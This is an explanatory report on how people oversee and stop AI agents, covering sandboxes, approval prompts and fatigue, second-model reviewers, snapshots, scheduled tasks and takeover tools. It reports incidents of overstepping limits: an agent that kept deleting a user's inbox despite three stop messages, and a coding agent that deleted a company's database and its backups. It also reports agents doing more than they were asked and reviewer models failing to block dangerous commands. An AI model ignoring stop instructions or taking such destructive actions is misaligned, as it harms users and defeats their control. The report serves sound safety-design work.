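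Users can also correct an agent by sending it a message while it works. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reads such a message only after the tool calls in progress finish, whereas an interruption discards the rest of the current turn. A message is therefore enough to change the order of a report, but it would arrive too late to save files that a running script is deleting.

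*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, includes a case where interrupting made sense. The user had asked for a README change, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

### Messages that don't stop the agent

When an OpenClaw agent emptied the inbox of Summer Yue, a Meta director, she tried to stop it with messages from her phone. A screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop three times by 6:03. The agent kept running delete commands. It stopped only after she killed all the processes on her Mac mini, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

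Yue explained that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working. She said her instruction to wait for approval was lost during compaction. She had thought of that instruction as an approval step, but it was only a sentence in the conversation. Her stop messages were also only text for the model, whereas killing the processes worked regardless of what the model did.

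Confining an agent can make it easier to stop everything it has started. For example, shutting down a virtual machine ends every program inside it, including background jobs that the harness has lost track of. But the shutdown can't recall a request that an email service or a shop has already received.

### How a boundary replaces approval prompts

OpenAI describes Codex's sandbox and approval policy as separate controls. The sandbox determines what Codex can do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask before going further. Together they let the user decide once for a whole area, such as a project folder, instead of separately for each command in it.

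Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. But it didn't say how many people or jobs the figure covers, or how it made the comparison. Its employees also know the product unusually well. The figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, or whether the agent made more mistakes that nobody saw. Anthropic wrote that sandboxing reduced prompts "safely" but gave no measurement of harm.

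*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatic approval inside a sandbox keeps the agent's access limited only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own settings.

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about its own staff's use of Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, which is a lot of interruptions for someone who wants the agent to work alone for an afternoon.

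### Whether fewer prompts get more attention

The argument for fewer prompts is that people stop reading requests after seeing too many, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read requests more carefully when they are rarer and easier to understand.

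Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline supports the argument about fatigue, but even the fresh testers missed the dangerous command about five times in six, so showing fewer prompts would solve only part of the problem. The exact rates may not apply to people working on their own laptops, because the testers had no files of their own at risk and Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing manual approval.

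*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people of agent-written code. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. The proposed changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period, but better agents could still explain some of the rise.

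Frequent prompts may also lead people to give up the sandbox's protection. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users switch Codex to full access, which removes the sandbox. They also found that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets any Python script run outside the sandbox without a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had approved everything in advance. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

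*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that if reviewers tire, a system that asks about every risky action can be less safe than one that asks about fewer. The paper applies a model of fatigue to scored actions and does not study people, but its argument fits the pattern in Anthropic's experiment.

### What users lose with the prompts

A prompt also lets the user see what the agent is about to do. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants often didn't think to specify a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent about to choose. The agent hadn't broken any rule, so no boundary would have stopped it and triggered a prompt.

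Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that did more than they had asked while staying inside the permitted workspace. The workspace boundary does not protect against this, and removing approval prompts inside it takes away the user's chances to correct the agent. For example, someone who asked an agent to sort photographs might get no prompt before it ran a script that renamed every picture.

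Users who stop approving each action manually might use the time they save to watch the agent or to run more sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* instead runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to. He returns to manual approval for work that affects other teams.

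On balance, the evidence favours fewer prompts, because people catch few problems when they approve one command after another. Prompts are still worth keeping when the user has a real choice to make, such as whether to agree to a plan, or when the agent is about to do something that can't be undone. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) calls such moments control points and argues that current agents are poor at identifying them.

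### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic and OpenAI now also offer to reduce prompts by having a second model review the agent's requests. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. In October it announced that most other Claude apps would follow.

The reviewing model in auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the reviewer's decision. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. If it has no interface for prompting the user, it ends the run.

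Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers. It caught 83% of an earlier set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

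Edits to files inside the project skip this review because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control. That is reasonable for source code, but most people keep no version history of their photographs. OpenAI's reviewer has a similar gap because it checks only requests to leave the sandbox.

### Five more actions in ten seconds

Suppose an agent has to pick out holiday photographs, email them to a relative and order prints. It acts every two seconds. By mistake it opens the Scans folder, which contains the user's documents, and the user needs ten seconds to notice and stop it. Dividing ten by two gives about five further actions. The numbers are invented, but they show how the consequences can build up:

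| Time after the mistake | Action | Can a snapshot undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Renames the scans | Yes |
| 4 seconds | Deletes scans that look like duplicates | Yes, if the snapshot includes them and the agent can't alter it |
| 6 seconds | Puts the scans in a public online album | No. The user can delete the album but not other people's copies |
| 8 seconds | Emails the scans to the relative | No. The user can only ask the relative to delete them |
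| 10 seconds | Pays for prints | No. The user has to cancel the order or request a refund |

Android's Computer Control allows at most about one action every two seconds when the assistant waits for the screen to settle. Agents that run commands can do far more damage in the same time. At the rate TechRadar reported for Claude Code, more than 450 files a second, a user who took ten seconds to stop the agent would lose over 4,500 files.

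Interrupting an agent partway through a task can't limit the damage if a single action causes all of it. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request deleted the database and its backups.

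Precautions that reduce the need to react quickly help more than reacting faster. If the user takes a snapshot first and requires approval before the agent shares, sends or pays for anything, the user can undo the first two actions in the table, and the other three happen only with the user's agreement.

### What a snapshot can restore

*Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for safer agents, divides actions similarly. Before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, the system saves the file's current state so that it can restore it if the user later finds the change harmful. The paper acknowledges that this can't guarantee to reverse effects outside the system, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions there.

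Reversing an outside action requires a second action that compensates for it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning the agent to an earlier checkpoint and then taking any available compensating actions. This requires a record of everything the agent has done since the checkpoint. A refund can compensate for a payment, at least financially, but an email to a relative can't be undone once they have read it.

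*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined. Even fewer systems could undo effects outside themselves. Most didn't record which decisions had followed from bad information, so they couldn't identify what needed repair.

Someone also has to choose the right snapshot. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically sound snapshot can contain bad work. If an agent begins misfiling photographs at ten o'clock and the computer takes a snapshot at noon, restoring it brings back two hours of mistakes. Restoring a snapshot from before ten would remove the mistakes, but also any captions the user had added since it was taken. Keeping several snapshots gives the user a choice, and restoring only the affected files preserves more of their own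 work.

The PocketOS case shows why the agent must not be able to delete the snapshots. On a laptop, that means keeping them outside the sandbox, for example on a drive that the user disconnects before the job starts.

### Tasks that run while the user is offline

Google's warning that users may be unable to stop a scheduled task while they are offline applies even to routine jobs. For example, Google suggests using Gemini Agent to go through unread email at seven every morning and archive whatever is unimportant. A user who is still asleep then can't press the stop button or take control.

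An approval requirement works better in this situation because the agent has to wait for an answer. Google says some scheduled browser tasks may need the user's confirmation, but it doesn't promise this for all.

When an agent runs on the user's own device, the user can sometimes delay a scheduled task by closing the laptop. When Anthropic introduced scheduled tasks in Cowork in February 2026, Willison noted that they ran only while the computer was awake and the Claude Desktop app was open. Cowork ran any missed task automatically when the computer woke up, so the user had to cancel the task to prevent it from running at all. Closing the laptop does not delay a task that runs entirely in the cloud.

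### Taking over in AgentBay

*AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba Cloud service that lets a person take over from an agent much as Gemini does, but on Windows and Linux as well as on Android and in a browser.

Each AgentBay session runs in its own virtual machine in the cloud. The agent controls the session through a programming interface, while a person can watch it live and use a mouse and keyboard in it. The person finds the page as the agent left it, and the agent can continue from whatever the person has changed. Nothing has to leave the virtual machine during these handovers. When the session ends, the service destroys the virtual machine.

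Piao and colleagues tested takeover with a browser agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could ask for help when it got stuck:

| Obstacle | Agent alone | Agent with human help |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement covering text the agent had to read | 27% | 97% |
| A CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs | 64% | 95% |
| A password the agent didn't have | Not possible | 100% |

Closing an advertisement took the person an average of five to eight seconds, and solving a CAPTCHA took 15 to 20.

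These results are weak evidence. The paper's list of contributions describes its evaluation as "with hypothetical data", and the paper doesn't say how many attempts each percentage is based on. All the researchers work for the company that sells the service.

Even taken at face value, the figures measure only how well a person can help an agent that asks, not whether the person would notice an agent confidently doing the wrong thing. Studies of people watching agents found that noticing such mistakes is harder. AgentBay's live picture responds in 117 milliseconds, compared with 122 for Microsoft's standard remote desktop system, but that difference matters little if a person needs ten seconds to notice a mistake.

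Taking over is also demanding, because the person has to work out what the agent has already done and what remains. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) proposes more precise control over coding agents, in which users could change or reject a single action, see what depends on it, and keep the work they had already checked.

### Watching without control

Some systems deliberately give observers no control. TerraLingua, a simulated world from the technology company Cognizant, lets people watch AI agents live together over many generations. The agents look for food, send messages to others nearby, and make objects that remain after they die. According to *TerraLingua* (2026), the research paper about it, agents use up energy over time and die when they run out or reach a fixed age.

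In observer mode, people follow the world through the "Anthropologist", another AI model that monitors the agents and writes their life stories. The purpose is to find out what the agents do by themselves. If spectators could stop a quarrel or tell an agent to share its food, it would be unclear whether cooperation came from the agents or the spectators.

People can still influence TerraLingua, though. On the project's web page, *TerraLingua*, Cognizant invites users to add their own agents, choose their personalities and underlying models, and place objects in the world for agents to find. Spectators can't steer in observer mode, but the world they are watching has already been shaped by people. They also depend on the Anthropologist's interpretation, although Cognizant says it logs every interaction, so a researcher could check the Anthropologist's stories against the logs.

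When no one can intervene, the boundary has to prevent all the harm. That is acceptable in TerraLingua because its agents act in a standalone world, where an agent that behaves badly can waste food or mislead its neighbours but can't damage a user's files or email account. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests more generally that a closed environment may justify developing agents that accept no human input, though it still gives the observer an off-switch. People who add an agent to TerraLingua supply an API key for its model, so they could presumably cut off their own agent by cancelling the key with the provider.

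A watch-only arrangement on a personal laptop needs similar conditions. The agent should work on a copy of the files, with no network access beyond its model, no login keys, and limits on running time and spending. If it needs the user's real inbox or a saved payment card, someone must be able to refuse an action before it happens.
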